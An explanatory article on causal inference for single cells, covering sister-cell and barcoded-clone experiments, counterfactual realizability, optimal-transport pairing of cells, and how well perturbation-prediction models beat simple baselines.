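$$\text{extrinsic (shared by the cell)} = \mathrm{Cov}(c, y), \qquad \text{intrinsic (separate for each gene)} = \tfrac{1}{2}E[(c-y)^2]$$

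Elowitz and colleagues found that randomness in gene expression itself and fluctuations in other cellular components both contribute substantially to the differences between cells. Two copies of a gene can therefore behave differently even in the same cell at the same moment.

The same formulas apply to sisters that both get the drug. In the fourth column of the table, both die in 40% of pairs, compared with 36% if their deaths were independent (0.6 × 0.6), so the covariance is 0.04. One sister dies and the other survives in 40% of pairs, and the separate part is half of that, or 0.20. The state that the sisters share therefore accounts for a sixth of the variation in who dies on the drug (0.04 out of 0.24).

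The method assumes that the two genes are regulated identically and that, in a given cell, chance affects each one independently. According to *Pathway dynamics can delineate the sources of transcriptional noise in gene expression* (2021), two such genes are rarely regulated identically, and in some systems nobody can guarantee their independence. The method overstates intrinsic noise if the genes respond differently to the cell's state, and it counts a chance event that affects both genes as a difference between cells. The 2021 paper proposes measuring the RNA and the protein from a single gene, which removes the need for two matching genes.

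Comparing two copies of a gene in one cell has an advantage over comparing sister cells, because the two copies share everything about the cell at that moment. But an experimenter can give the copies different conditions only through a local change, such as a mutation in the control sequence of one copy, whereas a drug reaches the whole cell.

### Sequencing one sister and treating the other

Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing back primed resistance in cancer via sister cells*, used sisters to get round the destruction of the cell. Their method, ReSisTrace, shows what a cancer cell's RNA looked like before it survived a treatment. It has five steps:

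1. Use a virus to insert a random sequence of 20 DNA letters, a barcode, into each cell. The cell passes it on to its daughters.
2. Halt the cells at the same stage of their cycle with a chemical, release them, and let them divide once.
3. Split the population at random. Sequence one half immediately.
4. Treat the other half, let the survivors recover, and sequence them.
5. Look up the survivors' barcodes in the first half. A cell there whose barcode survived counts as "pre-resistant", and a cell whose barcode did not survive counts as "pre-sensitive".

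The researchers ran this experiment on a line of ovarian cancer cells, using the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, the targeted drug olaparib, or natural killer cells, which are immune cells that attack tumours. A fourth group went through the same handling without treatment.

ReSisTrace relies on the assumption that the RNA of the sequenced sister can substitute for that of the treated one. To check this, Dai and colleagues measured the distance between cells in gene expression and found that random pairs were on average 46% further apart than sisters. Some of the distance between sisters is measurement error, since sequencing misses much of a cell's RNA, but sisters are clearly not duplicates.

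How similar sister cells are also depends on the gene. Genes whose expression was no more similar between sisters than between unrelated cells were expressed, on average, at 3.4% of the level of the other genes. Sequencing often misses RNA this scarce. Their RNA also breaks down faster, so the copies that both sisters inherited disappear sooner. Many of these genes belong to a signalling pathway that other studies have linked to unequal cell division. If such a gene determined whether a cell survived, measuring it in one sister would be a poor guide to the other.

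Some of the labels are also wrong. A barcode can be missing after treatment because the drug killed the cell, but also because the cell was lost, it never divided, or both sisters ended up in the half that was sequenced first. Dai and colleagues simulated these losses and estimated that more than 80% of the cells labelled pre-sensitive were labelled correctly.

Even in the untreated group, cells whose sisters survived the handling differed consistently in gene expression from cells whose sisters did not. For example, cells preparing to divide did better after being moved to a new dish. Without the untreated group, the team would have mistaken some signs of surviving the procedure for signs of resisting the drug.

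Interventions partly confirmed one finding, that cells resembling tumours with defective DNA repair seemed more vulnerable to natural killer cells. Repairing the defective *BRCA2* gene in the ovarian line made it more resistant. Two other cell lines with a repaired gene also became more resistant to natural killer cells from the donor used in the original experiment, but cells from other donors did not reproduce this.

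In ReSisTrace, the sequenced sister shows the starting state, but nobody learns whether it would have lived or died in an untreated dish, because the method does not measure two outcomes of one treatment decision. To measure both outcomes, the experimenter has to follow relatives into more than one condition.

### Splitting a clone over six treatments

In *Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments*, Dylan Schaff and colleagues exposed cells from the same clones to six treatments. They started with 350,000 melanoma cells, each with its own barcode, and let them divide about six times, which produced about 23 million cells, or about 65 per clone. They split these into 12 groups of 1.9 million, so each group had about five members of a typical clone. Each treatment went to two groups. The treatments were the targeted cancer drugs dabrafenib and trametinib, the chemotherapy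 drugs cisplatin and doxorubicin, acidic medium, and cobalt chloride, which mimics a lack of oxygen. Four weeks later, the team read the barcodes of the surviving cells to see which clones had grown most.

The design assumes that members of a clone are copies of each other, and the duplicate groups test this assumption. For example, the two groups on dabrafenib contained different cells from the same clones. If cells acquired resistance by chance after treatment began, the clones that did well in one group would be no more likely than others to do well in the second. For all six treatments, a clone in the top tenth in one group was significantly more likely than chance to be in the top tenth in the other. Whatever makes a clone resistant therefore lasts through about six divisions, far longer than the resemblance between sister cells after TRAIL.

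A result above chance does not mean that the copies are good, however. The agreement between duplicates also limits how much overlap we can expect between drugs. Suppose the two dabrafenib groups shared half of their top clones, and a dabrafenib group and a cisplatin group shared 40%. This would not show that 60% of the clones resistant to dabrafenib are vulnerable to cisplatin, because half of the top clones differ even between groups given the same drug.

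Schaff and colleagues compared the top clones for six treatments and found more overlap than expected by chance between every pair. The overlap was largest for dabrafenib and trametinib, which act on the same signaling pathway. Between 20% and 40% of the top clones for each treatment appeared on no other list, while 11 clones appeared on all six. Each list held roughly 500 to 1,000 of the 17,593 clones, so six unrelated lists would almost never have a clone in common.

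Treating near-copies of the same cell with different drugs gives evidence about whether a melanoma cell that survived dabrafenib would also have survived cisplatin. A trial with unrelated cells in each group would give only the survival rate for each drug.

Clone size can produce the same pattern without any difference in resistance. Suppose every cell has a 1% chance of surviving any of the treatments. A clone with 100 cells in each group then has a 63% chance of at least one survivor per treatment and a 6.5% chance of survivors in all six. A clone with five cells per group has a 5% chance per treatment and practically no chance of surviving all six. The large clone would look like a generalist although its cells are no more resistant. It would also tend to survive in both duplicates, so agreement between duplicates cannot rule out this explanation.

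Schaff and colleagues examined this in a second experiment, with about 200,000 barcoded cells, in which they sequenced some of the population before treatment. They correlated the sizes of the 750 largest clones before and after each treatment:

| Treatment | Correlation between clone size before and after |
|---|---|
| Trametinib | 0.07 |
| Dabrafenib | 0.11 |
| Cisplatin | 0.30 |
| Cobalt chloride | 0.41 |
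| Doxorubicin | 0.58 |
| Acidic medium | 0.71 |

A clone's initial size therefore explains very little about whether it resists the two targeted drugs, but a good deal about whether it survives acid or doxorubicin. Schaff and colleagues note that, except in acid, some of the largest surviving clones had started small. Even so, part of the overlap between acid and the chemotherapy drugs may reflect initial size.

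The gene *CD44* was more active before treatment in the clones that later resisted dabrafenib, trametinib and cobalt chloride. In a further test that did not use clones, the team sorted fresh cells by the amount of CD44 protein on their surface and treated equal numbers of high-CD44 and low-CD44 cells. The high-CD44 cells did better on the same three treatments, while the low-CD44 cells did better on doxorubicin. Since both groups started with the same number of cells, clone size cannot explain the difference.

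CD44 predicts resistance but may not cause it. When the researchers used a small peptide to block one of the protein's interactions, cells did not become consistently more sensitive to dabrafenib. The choice of marker also depended partly on how many clones they traced, since *CD44* dropped off the list when they traced ten per treatment instead of five.

### Which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample

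Experiments on sister cells and clones use several cells in place of one. Theorists have separately studied which counterfactual quantities an experimenter could measure on a single individual. Shpitser and Pearl had written that no experiment can reproduce both a piece of evidence and an action that contradicts it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that some experiments can.

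They call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it. This differs from identifiability, which concerns what can be calculated. Their main premise is that an individual can go through each causal mechanism only once. After a patient's body has responded to a drug, nobody can rerun that response without the drug. Giving an antidote and testing again does not solve this, because the patient may have developed a tolerance and would in effect be a different patient.

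The premise allows counterfactual randomisation, the procedure used in the earlier example of patients choosing between a doctor and an AI system. The experimenter records the treatment each individual would have taken, which a standard trial does not record, and then assigns a treatment at random. This yields samples from $P(Y_x, X)$, the joint distribution of the outcome under an assigned treatment $x$ and the individual's own choice $X$.

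In the three-dose version of the hospital example, subtraction narrowed the share of patients on no drug who would have survived on the full dose only to between 0% and 6.9%. Researchers could measure this share if doctors wrote down the dose they intended to give and a lottery then set the actual dose. They would calculate the survival rate among patients whose doctors wrote "none" but who received the full dose. This works if writing down a dose does not change the doctor's choice, and if the patients are like those in the records.

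A biologist could do something similar with cells by using a fluorescent tag to measure a protein's level in each living cell, then forcing that level up or down at random. The results would include the death rate among cells that naturally had a lot of the protein but had it forced low. This assumes that each cell's level would otherwise have stayed where it was when measured.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a test for what is possible when an experimenter has the greatest conceivable control. List every variable that the question involves, including the causes that feed into it, along with the condition under which the question needs each one. If any variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the answer. If none does, some experiment can, at least in principle. Applied to questions from earlier sections:

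| Question | What it requires from one individual | Can an experimenter sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| How would patients who would normally go untreated fare on the drug? | Natural choice; outcome with the drug | Yes |
| How many cells would die on the drug with protein M at its untreated level? | M without the drug; outcome with the drug | Yes, if the drug's two routes can be separated |
| How many cells would die both with and without the drug? | Outcome with the drug; outcome without it | No |
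| Would a cell that died on the drug have lived without it? | Outcome with the drug; outcome without it | No |

The last two rows fail for any causal diagram. Statisticians often start from what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from their premise.

The second row is possible because M and death are different variables, so each can respond to a different version of the drug. Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this with an imagined audit of software that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. The auditors suspect that the software penalises red cars, but a car's colour might also influence its speed, for instance through other drivers' reactions. The auditors take footage of a blue car and change its colour to red. The speed in the footage is still that of a car driven as blue, so the auditors can measure the direct effect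 of colour on the software's decision. The experiment works because the software gets the colour only from the pixels.

Robins and Richardson's proposal to split a drug into two parts does the same in a cell. But suppose the cell must first convert the drug into an active form, which both raises M and causes the other damage. Answering the question would then require the conversion step to run with the drug for one route and without it for the other. Conversion happens only once in each cell, so an experimenter who controls only the drug and M cannot sample the counterfactual outcome.

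Yang and Bareinboim place these experiments at levels 2.25 and 2.5, between rungs 2 and 3. At level 2.25, the experimenter records the natural value of a variable and then sets one new value for everything it affects. At level 2.5, the experimenter can set different values for different effects. Suppose a person's diet affects both weight and cholesterol. A question about their weight and cholesterol on one assigned diet, together with the diet they would have chosen, belongs to level 2.25. A question about their weight on one diet and cholesterol on another belongs to level 2.5, and makes sense as an experiment only if something can separate diet's route to weight from its route to cholesterol. A question about the same person's weight on two different diets belongs to neither level.

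The sister experiments fit this scheme. If one daughter gets the drug and the other does not, whether each daughter dies is a separate variable, observed under one condition. An experimenter can therefore estimate how often each combination of fates occurs by randomising which daughter gets the drug. The results are rung 2 facts about mother cells. They describe a single cell's two possible outcomes only if we assume that each daughter would have done exactly what its sister did, had it received its sister's treatment.

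A particular laboratory may not have the control that the theory assumes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* therefore states the required abilities, and notes that a counterfactual can be mathematically defined even if no experiment can access it. Raghavan and Bareinboim's test also needs a correct causal diagram without feedback loops, which is hard to obtain for a cell.

Data of this new kind can still help answer counterfactual questions when no one can sample the relevant distributions directly. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give a procedure for determining which other counterfactuals follow from any given collection of counterfactual distributions and a causal diagram. They also prove a limit on what anyone can calculate exactly from physically possible experiments without assuming more about the form of the functions. They derive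 bounds for some important quantities beyond that limit, and adding counterfactual data tightened the bounds in their simulations.

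## What a model can learn from biological measurements

Few laboratories record a cell's natural state and then randomise its treatment. Machine learning models of cells train mostly on much larger collections of ordinary measurements that record each cell once, under one condition. The rung of these measurements on Pearl's hierarchy limits what even a perfect model could learn from them.

### Training data by rung

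| Training data | Rung | What a perfect fit determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlases of undisturbed cells | 1 | How common each cell state is | The effect of any intervention |
| Perturb-seq and drug screens | 2 | The mix of cell states after each perturbation tried, in the cells tried | Untried perturbations; how one cell's outcomes pair up |
| Text and pathway databases | Mixed | What people have concluded | Whether they were right, and for which cells |

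Atlases such as the Human Cell Atlas catalogue cells from many tissues without intervening on them. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot learn from atlases alone what interventions do. Suppose a network has learned from an atlas that genes A and B rise together, as in the earlier example, and a user simulates a knockdown by lowering the network's input for A. The network will predict a lower level of B, which is correct only if A drives B. Adding diseased tissue to the atlas does not solve this problem, because researchers did not assign the disease.

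A Perturb-seq experiment randomly assigns which gene each cell loses, so its data are on rung 2. Drug screens such as sci-Plex provide the same kind of data for drugs at several doses. A model that fits such a screen perfectly predicts the correct distribution of RNA levels for every condition in the screen.

Careless sample handling can confound an experiment. If a laboratory processes the drug-treated cells on Monday and the controls on Tuesday, any difference between the days will look like an effect of the drug. Li and colleagues warn that batch effects can look like biological effects when a screen's records are incomplete.

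Databases such as Reactome, which covers pathways, and DrugBank, which covers drugs and their targets, hold conclusions that people have already drawn. Many are rung 2 claims based on experiments, but others may be based on correlations, and a bare entry like "A regulates B" does not show what kind of evidence supports it. Text adds rung 3 claims, such as a case report's conclusion that a mutation caused a patient's tumour.

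### Networks that fit perfectly and are wrong

A neural network may not recover the true causal model, even if it is large enough to approximate almost any function and has plenty of data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why. It defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. One background factor can be an input to several networks, which allows for hidden common causes.

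For any structural causal model without loops whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers on all three rungs. However, a neural version of the causal hierarchy theorem shows that for almost every true model, some neural causal model matches the lower-rung data exactly and is still wrong on a higher rung.

Their example is an invented study of diet and blood pressure. In the data, 37.5% of people who eat many vegetables have high blood pressure, compared with 69.6% of the others. Xia and colleagues write down four networks that reproduce these data exactly. The table compares them with the true model:

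| Model | High blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables | High blood pressure if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden cause | 37.5% | 69.6% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Hidden common cause, first version | 64.8% | 30.5% |
| Hidden common cause, second version | 21.1% | 30.5% |

Vegetables help in two of the networks, have no effect in one and do harm in another. Training only for fit to the data gives no basis for choosing among them. A fifth network would match the true model on every rung, but the data give no reason to choose it over the other four.

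A neural network can be built around a causal diagram, so that the part computing B receives input from A only if the diagram has an arrow from A to B. Xia and colleagues prove that the data and the diagram determine an effect if and only if every network that has this structure and matches the data gives the same effect. To test this in practice, one can train two such networks on the same data, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest, and check whether their estimates agree.

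If the diet diagram allows a hidden common cause, the two networks give 64.8% and 21.1% for the vegetable diet, which shows that the data do not determine the answer. If the diagram wrongly excludes a hidden cause, both networks give 37.5%, but the true figure is 46.9%.

Xia and colleagues tried the test on eight diagrams, with 10,000 simulated data points in each trial. By the end of training, the gap between the two networks was mostly below 3 percentage points for effects that the data determined, and mostly above 3 points for effects that the data did not determine. The method is guaranteed to work only if training is perfect, which they acknowledge is rare.

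The theorem also applies to the step from rung 2 to rung 3. A network could reproduce both death rates in the dish of tumour cells whether it modelled the nested, the independent or the opposed population, and a causal diagram would not be enough to determine which one it had modelled.

### Pairing cells at least cost

A screen yields one group of control cells and another group of treated cells, with no link between individual cells in the two groups. Many models create the link by optimal transport, which pairs the cells so that the total difference between their measurements is as small as possible.

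Suppose a gene's level is 1, 2 and 3 in three control cells, and 2, 3 and 4 in three treated cells. There are six ways to pair them. Here are three, with the total cost under three different rules:

| Pairing | Change in each cell | Cost: squared change | Cost: size of change | Cost: square root of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order (1→2, 2→3, 3→4) | +1, +1, +1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One responder (1→4, 2→2, 3→3) | +3, 0, 0 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
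| Reverse (1→4, 2→3, 3→2) | +3, +1, −1 | 11 | 5 | 3.7 |

With the usual penalty, the squared change, the pairing with the lowest total penalty has every cell rising by 1. If the penalty is the size of the change, the first two pairings tie. If it is the square root of the change, the pairing with the lowest total has one cell responding strongly and two not responding. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so the choice of penalty determines which pairing is selected. The average rise is a rung 2 quantity, so it is 1 in every pairing.

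In the dish, where each cell dies or survives, the least-cost pairing changes as few fates as possible. This pairing gives the nested population, so using it amounts to assuming that the drug never saves a cell. Many programs also blur the pairing by spreading each cell over several partners, which speeds up the calculation. Stronger blurring brings the result closer to the independent population, which in the dish would move the probability of necessity from 2/3 towards 0.8.

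Bunne, Stark and colleagues (2023) made the approach prominent with CellOT, a program described in *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*. They assumed that a perturbation changes cells by "a principle of minimal effort" and trained neural networks to find the map from control to treated cells that requires the least total change. Because this map is a function, it can also be applied to control cells outside the training data, such as those from new patients. They tested CellOT on two melanoma cell lines exposed to 34 treatments, and on RNA data from several other experiments.

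Bunne and colleagues scored CellOT by comparing the whole predicted population with the whole treated population. All three pairings in the table would get a perfect score by this measure, since each one produces the values 2, 3 and 4. They also point out that correlations between the measured features stay much the same after treatment, which suits optimal transport. But stable correlations do not favour the least-cost pairing over the reverse one, because the correlations would also stay the same if every feature were reversed, so that high became low and low became high.

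*Causal identification of single-cell experimental perturbation effects with CINEMA-OT*, which Dong, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, describes a method that tries to match treated and control cells by features the treatment did not change. The method separates the variation in RNA into independent components and drops those that differ between treated and control cells. It then pairs cells by the remaining components, which may reflect traits such as cell type or stage of the cell cycle. This requires the remaining components to be independent of the treatment and all components to combine linearly.

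Even if this worked perfectly in the dish with primed and unprimed cells, the probability of necessity could still be anywhere in the earlier range of 67% to 83%.

Drugs that kill cells cause a further problem, because sequencing covers only the survivors. Suppose control cells have levels 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, and a drug kills every cell at 3 but does nothing to the others. Ordinary optimal transport matches the whole control population to the survivors at 1 and 2, so it pairs all the 3s with 2s and half the 2s with 1s. This matching implies that the drug lowered the level in half the cells, although it did not change the level in any surviving cell.

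Dong and colleagues found that their method tolerates moderate shifts of this kind but can fail under large ones. They offer a version that resamples the cells to balance the groups, but note that their theoretical guarantee no longer holds in that setting.

Recent programs use the pairing as training data. Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable single-cell perturbation response prediction using energy-guided flow matching*, use optimal transport to make "pseudo-pairs" of control and treated cells. They then train a network to predict the direction and speed at which a control cell must move at each moment to reach its partner. The network also takes the drug, dose and cell type as inputs, so it can make predictions for combinations that nobody has tried. At each step, a second learned function nudges the cell towards states typical of the requested condition.

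Wrong pseudo-pairs can still give correct predictions for the population they came from, because every pairing reproduces that population. They can cause errors when the starting population changes. If all of a new patient's cells are at level 3, the in-order pairing predicts that the drug will take them to 4, the one-responder pairing predicts 3, and the reverse pairing predicts 2. An experimenter could test these predictions by treating the patient's cells, or by sorting cells by level before treatment, as Schaff and colleagues did with CD44. Experiments can therefore test what a pairing predicts for cells that differ visibly before treatment, but not how it pairs outcomes among cells that look the same.

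### When the least-cost pairing is the right one

De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, ask which causal models would make such pairings true. They assume that each variable has its own background factor, that these factors are independent, and that all of them can be worked out from a cell's measured state. A cell's state under one condition then determines its state under any other, which rules out new randomness after the cell receives the drug.

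When only one variable is measured, the pairing of untreated and treated cells that minimises the total squared change keeps the cells in rank order. This pairing is correct if the background factors that give one cell a higher level than another without the drug also give it a higher level with the drug.

With two or more variables, "rank order" no longer has a single meaning. Suppose the levels of genes A and B are independent in control cells, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A drug gives them a correlation of 0.8 but leaves the distribution of each gene on its own unchanged. Take a control cell with A at 1 and B at 0, and ask where it would be on the drug:

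| Rule | A on the drug | B on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Least total squared change | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Keep the cell's rank for A, then its rank for B among cells with the same A | 1 | 0.8 |
| Keep the cell's rank for B, then its rank for A among cells with the same B | 0.6 | 0 |

The second rule would be correct if the drug allowed A to activate B, and the third if it allowed B to activate A. De Lara and Ganassali prove that in a model without loops, the least-cost pairing is correct only if each gene's level with the drug depends only on that gene's level without the drug, and increases with it. The first row breaks this condition because B's new level depends on A. The least-cost pairing could be correct if the drug made the two genes activate each other equally strongly. Weinreb's method for inferring how cells move needed the same kind of symmetry.

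The first row also depends on how one scales the genes. Weighting changes in A much more than changes in B moves the answer towards the second row, and the opposite weighting moves it towards the third. For RNA data, CellOT measures distance in a compressed space learned by another neural network, so that network's training also affects the pairing.

Data can refute some of these assumptions. If every variable is a linear function of its causes plus its own background factor, the drug shifts every cell by the same amount, and the least-cost pairing is correct even with feedback loops. The treated and control populations can then differ only in their averages, so a change in the spread refutes the assumption. Passing this test doesn't confirm it. For example, control values of 1, 2, 3 and treated values of 2, 3, 4 pass, but they also fit the reverse pairing (1 with 4, 2 with 3, 3 with 2).

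A second check needs at least three conditions. If the pairings describe what each cell would do, going from control to drug 1 and then to drug 2 must take a cell to the same state as going directly from control to drug 2. Let drug 1 be the drug that correlates A and B, and let drug 2 double the spread of A without changing B. For a control cell with A = 0 and B = 1, the direct least-cost pairing gives A = 0 and B = 1 on drug 2, but the route through drug 1 gives A = 0.33 and B = 0.99. The three pairings therefore cannot all be correct, and the populations alone are enough to show this. Rules that rank one gene after another always pass this check, but they require a causal order and can still be wrong.

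*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives conditions under which data determine a unique counterfactual for outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. It describes each treatment condition by a continuous flow that carries the background factors to the outcomes at the lowest transport cost. The counterfactual is unique if nothing confounds the treatment, the distributions are smooth enough, and the true mechanism has this lowest-cost form. The paper extends the result to some cases with hidden confounding.

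They also state that the resulting map between conditions preserves order, but this is not always true with more than one variable. If two genes have a correlation of 0.8 in one condition and another condition multiplies the spread of one of them by 20, the combined map can reverse the order of some cells.

They tested the method on an artificial problem with known answers, in which each individual is an ellipse and the program must draw the whole ellipse from one point on it. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method in the same setting. They also generated chest X-rays showing how patients would have looked with, for example, a different age or disease. No true answers exist for these, so they checked whether changing nothing returns the original image, whether the requested change appears, and whether undoing it restores the original. They caution that passing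 such checks is not evidence of causal validity. The in-order and reverse pairings of the three cells would both pass all of them.

In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) show that recovering a model up to a relabelling of its background factors that preserves how they act is enough to determine every counterfactual, even if the true factors remain unknown. This can be done if the causal order is known, the background factors are independent, and each variable always rises with its own factor. A neural network with this structure can then answer rung 3 questions after training on rung 1 data, because the assumptions supply the information missing from the data.

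The conditions differ in how far a biologist can check them:

| Condition | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing confounds the treatment | Randomising the treatment ensures it |
| The causal order of the genes is correct | Yes, by experiments on the genes |
| The drug shifts every cell equally | Data can refute it but not confirm it |
| Least-cost pairings agree across three or more conditions | Yes, from the populations alone |
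| Each gene rises with its background factor under every condition | Not in general, since flipping the relationship under one condition can leave every experiment unchanged |
| A cell's state without the drug fixes its state with it | Only indirectly, for example with sister cells |

Real RNA data also don't fit the requirement of smooth distributions well, because they are counts, many of them zero. Suppose a gene reads zero in 60% of control cells and 30% of treated cells. If treatment lowers no cell's reading, it raises the readings of half the cells at zero, but those cells are all tied, so their ranks do not show which half. A common way to smooth the data is to add a little random noise, but this breaks the ties by chance.

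### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Papers on virtual cells use "counterfactual" for predictions on different rungs. Li and colleagues credit deep generative models with "useful counterfactual forecasts" for unseen combinations of conditions. A forecast of how a population of cells will respond to an untried pair of drugs is on rung 2, because someone can check it by treating fresh cells with both drugs. Wei and colleagues checked predictions this way against data they had held back from training, including three combinations of drug and dose, all the treated cells of one cancer cell line, and some pairs of drugs.

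Pearl's causal hierarchy allows a model to forecast the effects of an untried drug but does not guarantee that the forecast will be correct. The training data do not determine those effects, so the forecast depends on the assumption that the new drug resembles the drugs already tried. Experiments can show whether that assumption worked.

Dong and colleagues use "counterfactual" differently. They call their matches "counterfactual cell pairs" and compute an "individual treatment effect" for each cell, and both are rung 3 claims in Pearl's hierarchy.

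Some of the program's results do not depend on the pairing. For two treatments given together, it estimates how much the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The average of this difference over all cells depends only on the averages of the four populations. But the program also groups cells by how they responded, and these groups can change with the pairing. In the three-cell example, the in-order pairing gives one group, in which every cell rises by 1, while the one-responder pairing gives one responder and two non-responders.

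A third kind of prediction lies between these and is often mistaken for the second. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual cells: progress and challenges from mechanistic modeling to data-driven integration*, define the goal of a virtual cell as predicting the distribution of a cell's future measurements, given its present state and a perturbation. Like the earlier question of whether a cell's RNA predicts its survival, this is on rung 2, but ordinary screens cannot answer it directly. Models instead use untreated cells as substitutes for the treated cells before treatment. Researchers can test the result with Live-seq or by sorting living cells by a marker before adding the drug, but neither method can show whether a particular cell that died would have lived without the drug.

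### Mechanisms built in or learned from text

Some models start with biological knowledge instead of learning everything from measurements. GEARS uses known relationships between genes to predict the effect of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in any screen. RegFormer builds in a network of which genes regulate which. Cell2Sentence turns each cell into a "sentence" of gene names so that a general language model can process it. Older mechanistic models build in the most knowledge, because they specify the reactions as equations. If the equations were complete and correct, such a model could answer questions on every rung. Li and colleagues note that these models are laborious to build and hard to transfer from one type of cell to another.

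Prior knowledge can supply what observational data lack. In the example of the two correlated genes, a database entry showing that A activates B and that nothing else links them would favour one of the three mechanisms. The model could then predict that B will fall when someone knocks down A. Knowing how a drug kills can also justify assuming monotonicity, which lets a model give a single number for the probability of necessity.

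The model also inherits the mistakes and gaps in its sources. Researchers may have established that A activates B in liver cells, but that finding may not hold in neurons, where a third gene could drive both. A missing entry is harder to interpret because it may mean only that nobody has looked for an effect. A network that treats every missing entry as a missing arrow in a causal diagram assumes there is no direct effect, even where nobody has tested for one.

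A language model trained on papers has an additional problem. Perfect training would make it reproduce what scientists write, so if they often describe a correlation as an effect, it will learn to do the same.

Li and colleagues argue that prior knowledge should support evidence, not replace it, and that a pathway graph cannot make an unsupported extrapolation reliable. How much a wrong assumption matters depends on the question. If a model starts with the wrong assumption that A activates B, a large enough Perturb-seq experiment that includes A will correct it, provided the assumption is not fixed in the network. But more trials of the same kind will not correct a wrong assumption that a drug never saves a cell.

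## How perturbation models perform and what their scores show

Whatever a perturbation model's assumptions, researchers can test many of its predictions by training it on cells from some perturbations and comparing what it predicts for the others with the measurements. This tests claims about interventions (rung 2) but not counterfactuals (rung 3), because researchers observe each cell's outcome under only one condition.

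### Neural networks against simple sums

By 2024, several groups had published neural networks meant to predict the effects of untested perturbations. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven networks with deliberately simple methods. Five were foundation models, the best known being scGPT. Foundation models first learn from large collections of cells and then adapt to a particular task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, train on perturbation data.

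One task was to predict the effect of perturbing two genes together. The data came from K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline added up the two single effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average expression levels (on a log scale) after each single perturbation, and $y_0$ is the level in control cells. If perturbing gene A alone raises an RNA's level by 1 and perturbing gene B alone raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. Over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, every network had a larger error than this baseline.

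An interaction is a result that differs from the sum, so the sum cannot predict one. If the RNA rose by only 1, the two perturbations would be buffering each other, and if it rose by 2, they would be synergistic. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions in the data. No network detected them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from the control cells. That baseline differs from the sum wherever the single genes have large effects, so it predicts buffering there and is sometimes right.

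The other task was to predict the effect of perturbing a single gene that was missing from the training data. The baseline was the average expression over all the training perturbations. No network consistently beat this average or a simple linear model. Only a linear model that had learned from a perturbation screen in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Pretraining on atlases of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. One would expect this from the causal hierarchy, since an atlas is rung 1 data, although the networks may also have used their atlases badly.

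These results describe networks from 2024 and earlier, but the simple methods have remained hard to beat. Ma and Jiang (2026), in *PRAXIS-VirtualCell*, reran GEARS on 30 perturbations from the same leukaemia experiment, and the sum did better on 25. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, concerns a different task, predicting a stimulus's effect in a new group of cells from data on its effect in other groups.

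### How predicting the average earns a high score

For most genes, scGPT's predictions in the 2025 tests did not vary from one perturbation to the next. Some common metrics barely penalise this. Suppose that every knockdown in a screen stresses the cells in the same way, and that two knockdowns, A and B, also have small effects of their own:

| Change from control cells | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
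|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockdown A | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Knockdown B | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of the two | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

A model that predicts the average of A's and B's changes for both knockdowns has a correlation of 0.97 with the measured changes, although its predictions for A and B are identical. A model that predicts B's changes for A and A's for B still has a correlation of 0.88. Subtracting the average from all predictions and measurements reduces the first model's predictions to zero for every gene and gives the second model a correlation of −1.

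In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real data. Across ten datasets, predicting the average perturbed cell gave a higher correlation for untested single genes than CPA, GEARS or scGPT did. The networks scored better on datasets with more similar responses, and the correlation between similarity and score was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

A shared response can have several sources. In one screen of RPE1 cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting or early growth phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of controls, because many knockdowns damage chromosomes, which makes the cells stop dividing. This is a real effect of the interventions. In other screens, the experimenters had chosen genes from one pathway, so similar responses were expected. A high score can therefore be evidence about the effect of knocking down a typical gene on the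 list. That is a rung 2 question, but a much coarser one than the effect of knocking down a particular gene, which a user may suppose the score measures.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the control cell. All the scores for untested single genes fell to low levels, with scGPT slightly ahead. The researchers also checked whether each prediction was closer to the correct perturbation's result than to those of other perturbations. On average the networks barely beat the average perturbed cell, though scGPT did well for genes involved in making proteins.

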